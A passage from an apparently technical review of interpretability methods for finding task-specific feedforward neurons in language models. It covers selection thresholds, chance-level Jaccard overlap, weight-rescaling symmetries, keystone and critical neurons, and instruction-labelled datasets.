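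A fixed threshold keeps every neuron whose score exceeds some value, so the size of the set is itself a result. Armstrong and colleagues used a share of 0.60 as the threshold for strong preference. Between 0.65 and 1.14 percent of neurons passed it when they compared languages and code, and none did when they compared school subjects. But the same threshold is harder to reach when there are more categories, because a neuron with no preference has a share of 0.33 with three categories and 0.10 with ten.

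Significance thresholds need particular care with so many neurons. At the conventional 5 percent level, about 55,700 of Qwen3.8-27B's 1.1 million neurons would pass a t-test even if none responded differently to the two conditions.

Taking a top fraction avoids choosing a cutoff score, but it always selects some neurons. Kryvosheieva and colleagues' procedure selected 1 percent of the units even in their control with random labels. The fraction is also arbitrary, though they found the same patterns when they repeated their main analyses with 0.5 and 5 percent. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) varied the fraction for LAPE from 1 to 5 percent.

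A researcher can select the top-scoring fraction of neurons across the whole model or within each layer, and this choice affects which layers are represented in the set. *When Long Helps Short* (2025) found that the mean and variance of feedforward activations generally rose with depth in two fine-tuned models, but cautions that this may not hold elsewhere. Where it does, ranking neurons across the whole model by raw magnitude will select mostly late-layer neurons for any task. The researcher might then conclude that maths is a late-layer capability, even though the same method would also select mostly late-layer neurons for summarising.

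Scores that remove each neuron's scale avoid that problem, but the neurons they select can still be spread very unevenly across layers. In LLaMA-2 70B, the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest LAPE scores included about 7,000 in the second layer and only about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47. The model has 80 layers with 28,672 neurons each, so taking 1 percent of each layer would select about 287 neurons per layer. That would drop most of the neurons selected in the second layer and nearly triple the number in each of layers 5 to 47 by admitting neurons with higher entropy. Selecting by layer guarantees that every layer is represented, which helps when comparing what neurons do at different depths. But the set can't show where selective neurons are concentrated, because the researcher fixes the number per layer in advance.

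*Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) tried both and chose the five most active neurons in each layer, because that rule did best in its main experiment. Choosing a rule this way is reasonable for a practical application, but the result is weaker evidence about the model, since trying several rules makes it more likely that one does well by luck. A test on new prompts would show whether the advantage is real.

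The number of prompts also affects which neurons are selected. *RACE* (2026) scored neurons on growing subsets of 378 programming problems and compared each selection with the one from all 378, using the Jaccard index (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either). For the top 1 percent of feedforward neurons, the index was 0.58 with 10 problems, 0.82 with 100, and above 0.89 with 200 or more. A few prompts are clearly not enough, but the higher figures somewhat overstate how stable the selection is, because each subset is part of the full collection. Comparing two separate halves would be stricter.

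### How much overlap to expect by chance

The Jaccard index of sets $S_1$ and $S_2$ is

$$J = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_1 \cup S_2|}$$

It runs from 0 for sets with no neuron in common to 1 for identical sets. A value means little without the level that two random sets would reach. Suppose a model has $N$ neurons and each set is a random fraction $p$ of them. Any neuron is in both sets with probability $p^2$, so they share about $p^2N$ neurons. Together they contain $2pN - p^2N$, since adding the two sizes counts the shared neurons twice. The expected index is therefore about

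$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{p^2N}{2pN - p^2N} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

The chance level of the index is 0.05 percent for sets of 0.1 percent of the neurons, 0.5 percent for sets of 1 percent, and 1.0 percent for sets of 2 percent. An index of 5 percent would be a hundred times the chance level for the smallest sets but only about five times for the largest.

Some researchers, including Kryvosheieva and colleagues, instead report the shared neurons as a percentage of one set. The chance level for sets containing 1 percent of the neurons is then 1 percent rather than 0.5 percent. If two sets of equal size share a fraction $f$ of their members, the Jaccard index is $f/(2-f)$, so the 15 to 23 percent overlap that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found between different types of grammatical agreement corresponds to an index of about 0.08 to 0.13.

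The formula assumes that each set is spread evenly over the model. If two sets each contain 1 percent of the model's neurons and both lie within the same tenth of the layers, each holds 10 percent of the neurons there, and random choice within those layers gives an expected index of 5.3 percent instead of 0.5 percent. Two LAPE sets could therefore exceed the formula's chance level just because both have many neurons in the second layer. A fairer baseline would use random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer as the real ones.

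The index can also measure how much a result depends on the choice of score. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* selected 4,587 neurons with LAPE, 1 percent of the model's neurons, and 2,972 single-language neurons with its own score. The two sets share 989 of the 6,570 neurons that appear in either, an index of 0.15. Random sets of those sizes would share about 30, so the scores clearly respond to something in common, but 85 percent of the selected neurons appear in only one set.

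### Low overlap that comes from the score

Some scores produce low overlap between two sets whatever the model is like, so researchers need to consider the score before taking low overlap as a sign that the capabilities are separate, as they often do. For the three neurons in the table, selecting the single most active neuron for each task gives neuron A every time, so the overlap is complete. Selecting by share gives B for maths (0.82), C for code (0.33) and A for summarising (0.34), so there is no overlap. A is selected for summarising with a share barely above one third, and C is selected for code although it is more active on maths.

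This happens because a neuron's shares add up to one. B's share of 0.82 for maths leaves at most 0.18 for any other task. If the cut-off is above 0.5, no neuron can belong to two sets. A lower cut-off allows some overlap, but a high share for one task still makes a high share for another less likely.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that no neuron prefers any of four domains and that each share is 0.25 plus normally distributed noise, with the same variance for every neuron and domain. Because the four shares have a fixed sum, any two of them have a correlation of −1/3. The probability that a neuron is in the top 2 percent for two given domains is then about 0.0025 percent, compared with 0.04 percent if the rankings were independent. The expected Jaccard index of the two sets is about 0.06 percent, compared with 1.0 percent for random sets of the same size.

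Armstrong and colleagues selected the top 2 percent of neurons by excess share for English, code, Spanish and Chinese. The highest overlap index between any two sets was 0.29 percent, and most were below 0.1 percent. They describe the sets as essentially disjoint and attribute this to training data in which the four kinds of text hardly mix. But neurons without any preference would have produced sets about as disjoint, so the low overlap adds almost nothing to the case for separability. The shares above 0.60 show that some neurons are strongly selective, but these are at most about a seventh of the neurons selected.

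Other methods rule out overlap. Yu and colleagues assign each neuron to exactly one module, a simplification that they say captures the neuron's main function. Namazifard and Galke obtain "pure" culture neurons by removing from each culture's set any neuron that is also in the set for the associated language, which leaves 56.7 percent of the culture neurons on average. This share depends partly on the cut-off, because a neuron that narrowly misses the language set counts as purely cultural.

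Raw magnitude has the opposite bias, since neurons like A enter the set for every task and raise the overlap. For either kind of score, a better baseline is the overlap found after shuffling the task labels among the prompts and repeating the whole selection, because shuffling removes any real difference between the tasks. An upper reference is the overlap between two sets selected for the same task from separate halves of its prompts, since sets for different tasks are unlikely to overlap more than these do.

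## Why a large activation need not mean a large or specific effect

Every score described so far starts from the activation $a_i$, but a neuron adds $a_i v_i$ to the residual stream. A large activation may multiply a very short output vector, or one that points in a direction irrelevant to the task. Some neurons have both large activations and large effects, but they have them on every task.

### An arbitrary scale

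In a gated layer, a neuron's activation is $\text{act}(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x)$. Suppose someone multiplies $u_i$ by a number $c$ other than zero and divides $v_i$ by the same number:

$$a_i' = \text{act}(g_i \cdot x)\,(c\,u_i \cdot x) = c\,a_i, \qquad a_i' \cdot \frac{v_i}{c} = a_i v_i$$

The activation is now $c$ times as large, but the neuron adds the same vector to the stream, so the model gives the same output for every input. A negative $c$ also flips the activation's sign, and Gerstner and Schütze describe the case $c = -1$.

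In the gated toy layer from the first section, neuron 1 had an activation of −1.76 and neuron 2 had −0.81, so neuron 1 ranks first by magnitude. If $u_2$ changes from $(1, 1)$ to $(10, 10)$ and $v_2$ from $(4, 0)$ to $(0.4, 0)$, neuron 2's activation becomes −8.07. Neuron 2 now ranks first, but it still adds the same vector to the stream, about $(-3.2, 0)$.

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) states the symmetry for a whole layer, with a separate non-zero factor for each neuron. So for any token on which no activation is exactly zero, one can choose factors that put the neurons in any order without changing what the model computes. A ranking of neurons by raw activation therefore depends partly on a scale that does not affect the model's behaviour.

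In plain ReLU layers, $k_i$ and $v_i$ can be rescaled in the same way, but only for positive $c$. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that scaling the gate weights of a SwiGLU neuron changes the function, because $\text{Swish}(cz)$ is not $c$ times $\text{Swish}(z)$. Gate values therefore have a fixed scale, but Yin and Li's experiments showed that these values are a poor guide to which neurons a model needs.

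Many of the scores from the previous section are unaffected, because they compare a neuron only with itself and the factor cancels.

| Score | What happens when $u_i$ grows by a factor $c$ and $v_i$ shrinks by it |
|---|---|
| Mean activation magnitude on a task | Changes by a factor of $\lvert c \rvert$ |
| Difference between a neuron's mean magnitudes on two tasks | Changes by a factor of $\lvert c \rvert$ |
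| Share, z-score, t-statistic or entropy, computed from magnitudes | Stays the same |
| Frequency of gate values above zero | Stays the same |
| Frequency of activations above zero | Stays the same if $c$ is positive, but counts the negative activations instead if $c$ is negative |
| Activation magnitude times the length of $v_i$ | Stays the same |
| Activation times the gradient with respect to it | Stays the same, because the gradient shrinks by the factor $c$ |

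Gradients alone have the same problem. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that rescaling can produce any ranking of components by the size of their weight gradients. In one example, Kim rescaled the attention weights of ELECTRA, a language model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, without changing its predictions. Kim then tested the removal of the 15 percent of attention heads (the parallel units of an attention sublayer) with the smallest gradients. Choosing the heads using the original weights left the model with 50.92 percent accuracy, close to guessing, while choosing them using the rescaled weights left it with 94.84 percent. The two selections differed in only four of 22 heads.

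Researchers may use a model with rescaled weights without knowing it. Kim notes that some methods of quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, first move scale from one weight matrix to another. Ranking neurons by activation magnitude could then give different results for the quantised model and the original, even if the two models gave nearly identical answers.

### What training does to the scale

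A reasonable reply is that training does not leave the scale to chance. Most models train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions with small weights. Among all the equivalent versions of a neuron, weight decay favours the one with the smallest value of

$$c^2\lVert u_i \rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert v_i \rVert^2}{c^2}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the length of a vector. This sum is smallest when the two rescaled vectors are equally long. If $u_i$ has length 0.5 and $v_i$ has length 2, for example, the squares add up to 4.25, and a factor of 2 makes both lengths 1 and lowers the sum to 2. *PathProx* (2022) proves a general version of this result for units such as ReLU neurons: at a minimum of the training objective with weight decay, a unit's input and output weights have equal length.

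The two lengths also move towards each other during training. Since rescaling does not change the model's error $L$, the derivative of $L$ with respect to $c$ is zero, which means that $u_i \cdot \nabla_{u_i} L = v_i \cdot \nabla_{v_i} L$. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, with weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the two gradient terms cancel and leave

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\lVert u_i \rVert^2 - \lVert v_i \rVert^2\right) = -2\lambda\left(\lVert u_i \rVert^2 - \lVert v_i \rVert^2\right)$$

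The imbalance therefore shrinks exponentially. The equations for two-layer ReLU networks in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) lead to the same result. Without weight decay, the imbalance would stay constant under such training. However, *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows that the randomness of training on small batches also pushes the lengths towards approximate balance.

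These arguments reduce the problem but do not remove it. Large language models usually train with variants of the Adam optimiser, and the derivation above does not hold exactly for them. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) found that the imposed scale affects how SwiGLU models train. In a 48-layer model with rescaled weights, ordinary training ended with a perplexity 34.78 points higher than training with a method designed to correct for the rescaling. The corrected model nearly matched the perplexity of 28.48 reached by a model without rescaled weights. This result comes from a single run.

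Measurements of trained models suggest that the imbalance is mild. Kim examined eight public models and found that factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance their paired weights. But these were attention weights, so the range for individual feedforward neurons may be wider. The lengths of $u_i$ and $v_i$ depend only on the weights, so a researcher can check a particular model without running it.

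Raw activations would not be comparable between neurons even if $u_i$ and $v_i$ had equal length within each neuron. Suppose both vectors have length 1 in one neuron and length 3 in another, and the two neurons have the same gate value and the same cosine similarity between $u_i$ and the input. The second neuron's activation is three times as large as the first's, but it adds a vector nine times as long. Ranking by activation then gives the right order but understates the difference. If the cosine similarity were four times as large in the first neuron as in the second, the first would rank higher by activation, but the second would still add a vector more than twice as long.

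Even so, the *Prox* experiments suggest that raw magnitude is a fair rough guide within a layer. If scales varied greatly, keeping only the neurons with the largest activations would have discarded many with large contributions and damaged the model more. Localisation needs a more precise guide, however, because a researcher looking for maths neurons may keep only 1 percent and use the same set throughout, whereas Liu and colleagues kept almost a third and chose them afresh for every token.

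### Weighting an activation by its output

The simplest remedy is to multiply the activation magnitude by the length of the output vector. The product $|a_i|\,\lVert v_i \rVert$ is the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the stream, and it does not depend on $c$. *WINA* (2025) speeds up models with the same idea, ranking each value by its magnitude times the length of the weight vector it multiplies. It argues that rankings by activation alone ignore the effect of the next weight matrix.

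The table applies this to the three invented neurons from the previous section, with output vectors of length 0.1, 2.0 and 0.5.

| Neuron | Activation magnitude on maths | Output length | Contribution on maths | Contribution on code | Contribution on summarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

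Ranking the neurons by activation magnitude on maths gives A, C, B, and ranking them by contribution gives the reverse order. Neuron A's activation is ten times B's, but the vector it adds is only half as long as B's.

The weighting corrects for size but not for lack of preference. Neuron A still makes the largest contribution to summarising, although it contributes almost equally to all three tasks. The weighting doesn't change a neuron's shares, so a neuron that adds almost nothing can still have a high share for one task. It therefore makes sense to use both measures, for instance by requiring a minimum contribution and then ranking the remaining neurons by share.

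Dividing each contribution by the length of the residual stream at that point makes contributions from different layers more comparable. The model normalises the stream before each sublayer, so adding a vector of length 1.8 changes the next sublayer's input much more if the stream has length 10 than if it has length 100.

Some neurons have important effects when their activations are small. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) studied neurons in Llama-3.1-8B whose values before the activation function have an unusual distribution. Clamping only the negative values in the top 1 percent of these neurons in each layer increased perplexity far more than doing the same to random neurons, and it damaged grammar in particular. Swish turns every negative input into a value between about −0.28 and zero, so a ranking by the size of gate values would give these inputs little weight.

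### Where the output points

Length says nothing about direction. Suppose two neurons in a layer add $(0, 6)$ and $(0, -6)$ to the stream. Each contribution has length 6, but together they change nothing. To detect such cancellation within a layer, a researcher can project each neuron's contribution onto the layer's total output $o$:

$$p_i = \frac{a_i v_i \cdot o}{\lVert o \rVert}$$

These projections sum to the length of $o$, and a neuron's projection is negative if its contribution points against $o$. We cannot tell from the projections whether a later layer cancels the output.

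A contribution can also remain in the residual stream and have no effect. Later components read the stream through dot products with their own weights. If a neuron's output vector is at right angles to all the weights that matter for a prompt, the answer stays the same however active the neuron is. The contribution can also favour the wrong answer. Let $r$ be the direction that raises the score of the correct answer relative to its nearest rival. Ignoring the final normalisation, the neuron's direct effect on the gap between the two scores is $a_i(v_i \cdot r)$, which can be negative. If $r$ has length 1, neuron B's contribution of 1.8 on maths could change the gap by anything from −1.8 to +1.8.

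Some of this is visible in the weights themselves. Gerstner and Schütze compared the direction of each neuron's output vector with those of its two input vectors. The comparison between $u_i$ and $v_i$ is particularly informative. When a neuron adds its output to the stream, the match between the stream and $u_i$ changes by

$$a_i\,(u_i \cdot v_i) = \text{act}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot v_i)$$

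Ignoring normalisation, this multiplies the existing match $u_i \cdot x$ by $1 + \text{act}(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot v_i)$. With a gate value of 2 and $u_i \cdot v_i = 0.3$, the match grows by a factor of 1.6. With $u_i \cdot v_i = -0.3$, it shrinks to 0.4 of its size. Gerstner and Schütze call neurons that strengthen what they detect enrichment neurons and those that weaken it depletion neurons. The cosine they use to distinguish the two measures how closely two vectors align and does not depend on the scale $c$ or its sign.

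In all 12 models examined, the median cosine between $u_i$ and $v_i$ was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons had an output vector clearly aligned with or opposed to one of their input vectors, rising to half in layers 7 to 11. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) likewise describes the final layers as refining the prediction by suppressing noisy components. Ranking neurons by raw magnitude favours late layers in some models, and may therefore select many neurons that suppress candidate words instead of promoting them.

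Gerstner and Schütze's case studies in OLMo-7B show how a large activation can mislead. One depletion neuron in the last layer lowers the score of "again", but its strongest positive activations often fall on punctuation before words like "meanwhile" or "instead", perhaps because "again" is also a likely next word there. A researcher who saw only those texts might think the neuron promotes "meanwhile". The example also shows that a neuron can oppose what it detects without being harmful, since suppressing a wrong word helps the right one.

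Another neuron promotes "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses it if the activation is positive. Averaging its activation magnitude over a task combines both effects, so the neuron could rank highly whichever was more common. Recording the average signed value of $a_i(v_i \cdot r)$ alongside the magnitude would separate them, at least for tasks with a single correct next token.

Gerstner and Schütze chose these neurons because they were easy to interpret, and all come from the last few layers. They inferred the neurons' roles from weights and example texts, without ablating the neurons. The cases are good evidence that direction can change the meaning of an activation, but they don't show how often it would reverse the conclusion about a typical neuron.

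### Neurons that are strong on every task

A neuron may pass all these checks on maths prompts without being specific to maths. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, searched for neurons that are highly active on every task and found that a handful, which they call keystone neurons, can be indispensable.

Their procedure uses only four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a maths problem, a programming task and a word problem in Chinese. The model writes a full answer to each, and the researchers average every neuron's activation magnitude over the generated tokens. For each prompt, they list the most active neurons within each layer and type of weight matrix, then keep only the neurons that appear in all four lists. They then rank these neurons and set more and more of them to zero until the model fails.

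Removing just 30 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks, from 62.7 percent on MMLU (general knowledge), 45.0 percent on MATH500, 69.6 percent on MGSM (maths in several languages) and 48.2 percent on EvalPlus (programming). Perplexity on web text rose from 9.7 to 1,939. Removing 30 random neurons instead changed accuracy by no more than about 2.5 percentage points on any benchmark.

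Ji and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly than usual, counting channels of the attention sublayers as well as channels of the feedforward up- and down-projections. By this definition, Llama-3.1-8B has 1,245,184 neurons, about 2.7 times its number of feedforward neurons. The result therefore does not show that 30 feedforward neurons, or any particular number of them, can disable the model.

The zeros are also less surprising than they look, because the researchers enlarged the set until the model failed. Their controls are more informative. The keystone set in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 90 neurons. Removing 1,408 random neurons from the same model barely affected it, and accuracy reached zero on all four benchmarks only when they removed 144,064. Removing neurons with unusually large weights lowered MATH500 accuracy from 49.6 to 29.5 percent on average but did not make the model collapse.

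The selection was also stable. Ji and colleagues repeated it with five separate groups of prompts, and the average Jaccard index between the resulting sets of neurons was 0.87 for Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.74 and 0.97 across 19 models. However, all five groups drew on the same four benchmarks, and the maths and general-knowledge prompts reused the same answer-format instructions, so this stability does not guarantee that quite different tasks would select the same neurons.

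Qwen3-8B could evidently still predict ordinary text fairly well after its benchmark scores collapsed. Accuracy on all four benchmarks fell to zero, but perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, compared with 17.2 after random removal. Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would earn about 25 percent, so a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving answers the scoring could recognise. This is a serious failure, but a different one from losing all knowledge of the subjects. Random removal alone cut the model's MATH500 accuracy from 94.2 to 63.8 percent, so that benchmark is a noisy measure of what a neuron does.

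When Ji and colleagues replaced each keystone neuron's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its average over a response, or with its value at the first generated token, accuracy was still zero in every case. Accuracy apparently depends on these activations varying from token to token, even though they vary little relative to their size.

Training a model's keystone neurons, which affect everything it does, can improve its maths even if those neurons are not specific to maths. When Ji and colleagues trained only the keystone neurons' weights in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on maths problems, MATH500 accuracy rose from 23.6 to 29.8 percent, compared with 25.0 percent when they trained every weight. The same approach also worked better than full training on a safety-classification task, with 73.4 percent accuracy against 69.2.

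### Massive activations and critical neurons

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar dependence on very few values in the residual stream. In LLaMA2-7B, up to four of about 40,000 entries in a short text were enormous. The largest was around 2,600, while the median was 0.2. These large entries always appeared on the first token and on the first full stop or line break, in the same two positions of the vector.

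Setting these four entries to zero at the layer where they first appeared reduced average accuracy on five tests from 68.95 to 36.75 percent, but setting them to their average values left it at 68.94 percent. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations work as constants, and show that these activations draw much of the model's attention to the tokens that carry them.

The sharp contrast with keystone neurons is partly due to how the researchers intervened. Sun and colleagues changed a few entries in one layer, only at the tokens where those entries were large. Ji and colleagues set each neuron to one value at every generated token, in many layers at once. Even if a neuron's role at certain tokens was to supply a constant, an average over many tokens could be wrong for nearly all of them.

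Massive activations, which are very large values in the residual stream, can affect the search for neurons involved in a particular task. A feedforward neuron that writes one of these values on the first token will look active on any task, because every prompt has a first token. Recomputing the average without the first few tokens shows whether a neuron's high score depends on them.

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal disables a model. They ranked neurons by sensitivity to noise rather than by activation magnitude. They added random noise to the model's representation of a 30-token text 100 times, measured how much each neuron's activation changed on average, and removed the most sensitive neurons one by one until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In the 21 models they tested, this took between 3 and 45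 neurons, mostly in the down-projection.

The damage was often sudden. In a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model asked for the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 0.74 after one neuron was removed, 0.46 after two and 0.000005 after three. Removing each neuron separately and averaging the effects would have missed most of this damage. The severity varied greatly between models. Removing three neurons raised the perplexity of Gemma-7B from about 10 to more than $10^{21}$, while removing 45 from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct raised it from 7.4 to 101.

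The critical neurons that Qin and colleagues report may not be feedforward neurons in the usual sense either. They count over 1.1 billion neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model, about a thousand times the number of feedforward neurons in Qwen3.8-27B. If their down-projection units are entries of the vector that the layer writes to the residual stream, removing one could delete a massive activation. They say they ruled out that the critical neurons are merely outliers in scale, but the overlap with massive activations would be worth testing directly.

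### Why to exclude these neurons before selecting a set

All three groups matter greatly to the model, but none is specific to one capability. If a set of supposed maths neurons happens to include a few neurons from these groups, and those few are enough to break the model, removing the set will bring maths accuracy close to zero, while removing a random set of the same size will do almost nothing. The set is then necessary for maths by the usual definition, but it is just as necessary for translation and programming. The random control doesn't detect this, because a random set is very unlikely to contain the neurons responsible.

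They also distort comparisons between sets. Like neuron A, they increase the overlap between sets selected by raw magnitude, and even scores such as the share do not always exclude them.

A researcher can avoid both problems by excluding these neurons before scoring any task, as Armstrong and colleagues did with the most active 0.1 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, that would be about 459 of 458,752 feedforward neurons. Ranking by $|a_i|\,\lVert v_i \rVert$ would be safer than ranking by activation magnitude alone, because a general neuron with a long output vector can have a modest activation. Fixing the rule in advance also keeps the researcher from discarding neurons because they spoil the result.

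No single cut-off will suit every model. Ji and colleagues found 22 keystone neurons in Llama-3.2-1B but 11,483 in a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts Qwen3 model. A post by the company Ceramic, *language models are getting harder to kill*, reports that most of the mixture-of-experts models in its sample have no "super weight", a single weight whose removal ruins the output. Removing the candidate neurons and measuring performance on several unrelated tasks is more reliable than assuming that the top 0.1 percent will contain the right ones.

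Excluding every neuron with a high average magnitude can remove neurons that matter for a particular task. A neuron with a magnitude of 9 on code and summarising but 20 on maths has a high average, yet it responds more to maths and may be important for it. Excluding only neurons that are among the most active on every task and show little preference for any of them would keep this one in the analysis. Running the selection with and without the excluded neurons shows whether the conclusion depends on the exclusion criterion.

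## Tying neurons to the capabilities an instruction requires

After excluding the neurons that are strong on every task, researchers still have to find which others respond when a prompt requires a particular capability. For addition, they can write the prompts and controls by hand. That is impractical for everything people ask a chatbot to do, so some researchers start from large collections of instructions. They label each instruction with the capabilities it requires, record activations, and look for neurons that respond whenever a label applies.

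### Labelling the instructions

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used an early form of this procedure in *Configurable Foundation Models*. Their data came from Infinity-Instruct, a dataset of user prompts and model-written responses, with each prompt labelled by the abilities it requires. From thousands of labels they picked 66 by hand and grouped them into seven functions: coding, maths, linguistic analysis, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. For instance, a question about selecting unique elements from a Python list counts as 1 for coding and 0 for translation.

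The grouping involves judgement. "Geometry Knowledge" was grouped under knowledge rather than maths, so responding to geometry lowers a neuron's score as a maths neuron. Any such label also describes what a person would need to carry out the instruction, which may differ from what the model does. For example, a model can answer "What is 12 times 12?" from memory instead of calculating.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, instead collected instructions by type, so each was already labelled. Their dataset, HexaInst, has 1,200 instructions, 200 for each of six types: classification, code, general question answering, generation, maths and summarising. DeepSeek R1 wrote half of each type, and the rest came from public benchmarks. Two graduate students then checked the instructions for errors, including wrong types, and a PhD student settled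 their disagreements. Zhang, Gao and colleagues don't report how often the two students disagreed, which would have shown how clear the distinctions between the six types are.

Many real instructions require several capabilities at once. Suppose 60 of 100 coding instructions also require maths, but 10 of 100 non-coding instructions do. A neuron that responds only to maths will be active on 60 percent of the coding instructions and 10 percent of the non-coding ones, so it will look like a coding neuron. Comparing coding with non-coding instructions among the 70 that require maths would reveal the mistake, because the neuron is equally active on both.

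Xiao and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only prompts that belong to exactly one of their seven functions. This makes the labels cleaner, but it discards the prompts that could show whether a coding neuron still responds when coding is combined with maths. The remaining coding prompts may also require abilities outside the seven functions. No labelling scheme of this kind can find the neurons for an ability that every instruction requires, such as reading the request, because there are no instructions without it to compare against.

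### How well a neuron separates one function from the rest

With 1,000 prompts per function, Xiao and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation magnitude over the tokens of each prompt. They then scored how well these averages separated the prompts that require a function from the others, using average precision. To compute it, one ranks all $n$ prompts by the neuron's activation, goes down the list, and at every prompt with the label notes what fraction of the prompts so far have it. The score is the mean of these fractions:

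$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{n} y_k \cdot \frac{y_1 + \dots + y_k}{k}$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 if the prompt in position $k$ has the label and 0 otherwise, and $P$ is the number of prompts with the label. If a neuron's ranking of four prompts is coding, translation, coding, history, its score for coding is $(1/1 + 2/3)/2 \approx 0.83$. If both coding prompts came last, the score would be $(1/3 + 2/4)/2 \approx 0.42$. For a neuron whose ranking is unrelated to the label, the score is close to the share of prompts that have the label, which is one seventh (about 0.14) in this experiment.

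Average precision depends only on the order of the prompts when ranked by the neuron's activation, so rescaling the neuron's weights does not change it. For the same reason, a neuron with very small activations can get a perfect score. The score also misses neurons that become less active when a capability is required.

In most layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the best neurons scored above 0.8 for coding, maths and translation. Scores that high on 7,000 prompts cannot be due to chance, even for the best of many thousands of neurons. The average neuron scored about the same as a random one, and scores dropped quickly below the top neurons, so only a small minority of neurons tracks any one function closely.

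Xiao and colleagues suggest that these three functions stand out because they involve text very different from ordinary English. That explanation weakens the link to capability, because a neuron that responds to brackets, digits or Chinese characters could score as well as one that takes part in programming, calculating or translating. The labels alone are not enough to tell them apart.

For each function, they then set the 5 percent of neurons with the highest scores to zero, about 23,000 neurons in the Llama model, and measured the rise in perplexity on all seven functions. Perplexity generally rose most on the function whose neurons they had removed. The sets for the other functions serve as controls, since they are equally large and come from the same procedure. But higher perplexity on code doesn't show that the model's programs became less correct, because removing neurons that track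 code syntax would raise it either way.

The two exceptions were the knowledge neurons in Llama and the translation neurons in Mistral. Removing either set significantly damaged every other function too. The suggested cause is that these sets included neurons that are active on most inputs. Excluding such general neurons in advance is meant to prevent this problem. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) removed the neurons common to all its tasks from each task's set, and the remaining neurons affected mainly their own task when ablated.

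The seven sets also overlapped little, except that those for translation and linguistic analysis shared more neurons than the 5 percent expected of random sets. Low overlap is weak evidence here because if coding prompts rank highest for a neuron, other prompts must rank lower, so the score itself reduces overlap, much as shares do. The overlap between translation and linguistic analysis is more informative because it occurred despite this effect. Yu and colleagues cite the same work as having found considerable overlap between sets, whereas Xiao and colleagues call the sets distinctly different, so the result can evidently be read either way.

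### Overlap within and between types of instruction

SPARCOM, a framework from Zhang, Gao and colleagues, selects a separate set of neurons for each instruction rather than scoring neurons for a whole instruction type. It keeps the neurons whose gate values have the highest activation frequency over the instruction's tokens. It then computes the Jaccard index between the neuron sets for pairs of instructions and averages it within and between types.

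Instructions of the same type shared more neurons than instructions of different types in all four chat models tested: two from the LLaMA-2 family, one from Mistral and one mixture-of-experts model from Qwen. The difference was clearest for classification, summarising, code and maths. The overlaps appear only as shades in a heat map, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. The averages within types also seem to include each instruction's perfect overlap with itself, but with 50 instructions per type this adds at most 0.02.

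They call the selected neurons "instruction-specific", but the selection method does not require them to be specific to an instruction. It uses the activation frequency from LAPE, the entropy score for language neurons, but omits the entropy, which is the part that compares categories. A neuron that is active on every token of every instruction would therefore be in all 1,200 sets. Only the later comparison of overlaps provides evidence about specificity, and it applies to whole sets rather than individual neurons.

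The model also probably doesn't exercise the capability while SPARCOM records it. One classification instruction in HexaInst is "Can you evaluate the emotional response in this online marketplace comment?", with no comment attached. One summarising instruction is to write a synopsis of a book, but the book isn't provided. The recordings cover the instruction's tokens, so for examples like these they can show only how the model processes a request to classify or summarise.

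The wording and origin of the instructions may explain part of the overlap. Zhang, Gao and colleagues attribute the high overlap between classification and summarising to shared skills. However, the benchmark half of both types comes from the FLAN Collection, whose instructions often follow similar templates. The synthetic classification instructions are also less varied than the label suggests, because the prompt given to DeepSeek R1 asked only for sentiment classification. Since each type is half synthetic and half benchmark instructions, the dataset could be used to test whether synthetic and benchmark maths instructions share more neurons with each other than synthetic maths instructions share with synthetic code instructions. Zhang, Gao and colleagues do not report this comparison.

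Instruction length may also affect the overlap. In the Qwen model, the most frequently used experts were active about half as often on question-answering and generation instructions as on classification, code and maths instructions, which suggests that the question-answering and generation instructions are about half as long. Frequencies estimated from fewer tokens are noisier, and noise lowers the overlap between any two sets. This could partly explain why the overlap within types was less clear for question answering and generation. Length would not explain why two code instructions share more neurons than a code and a maths instruction do.

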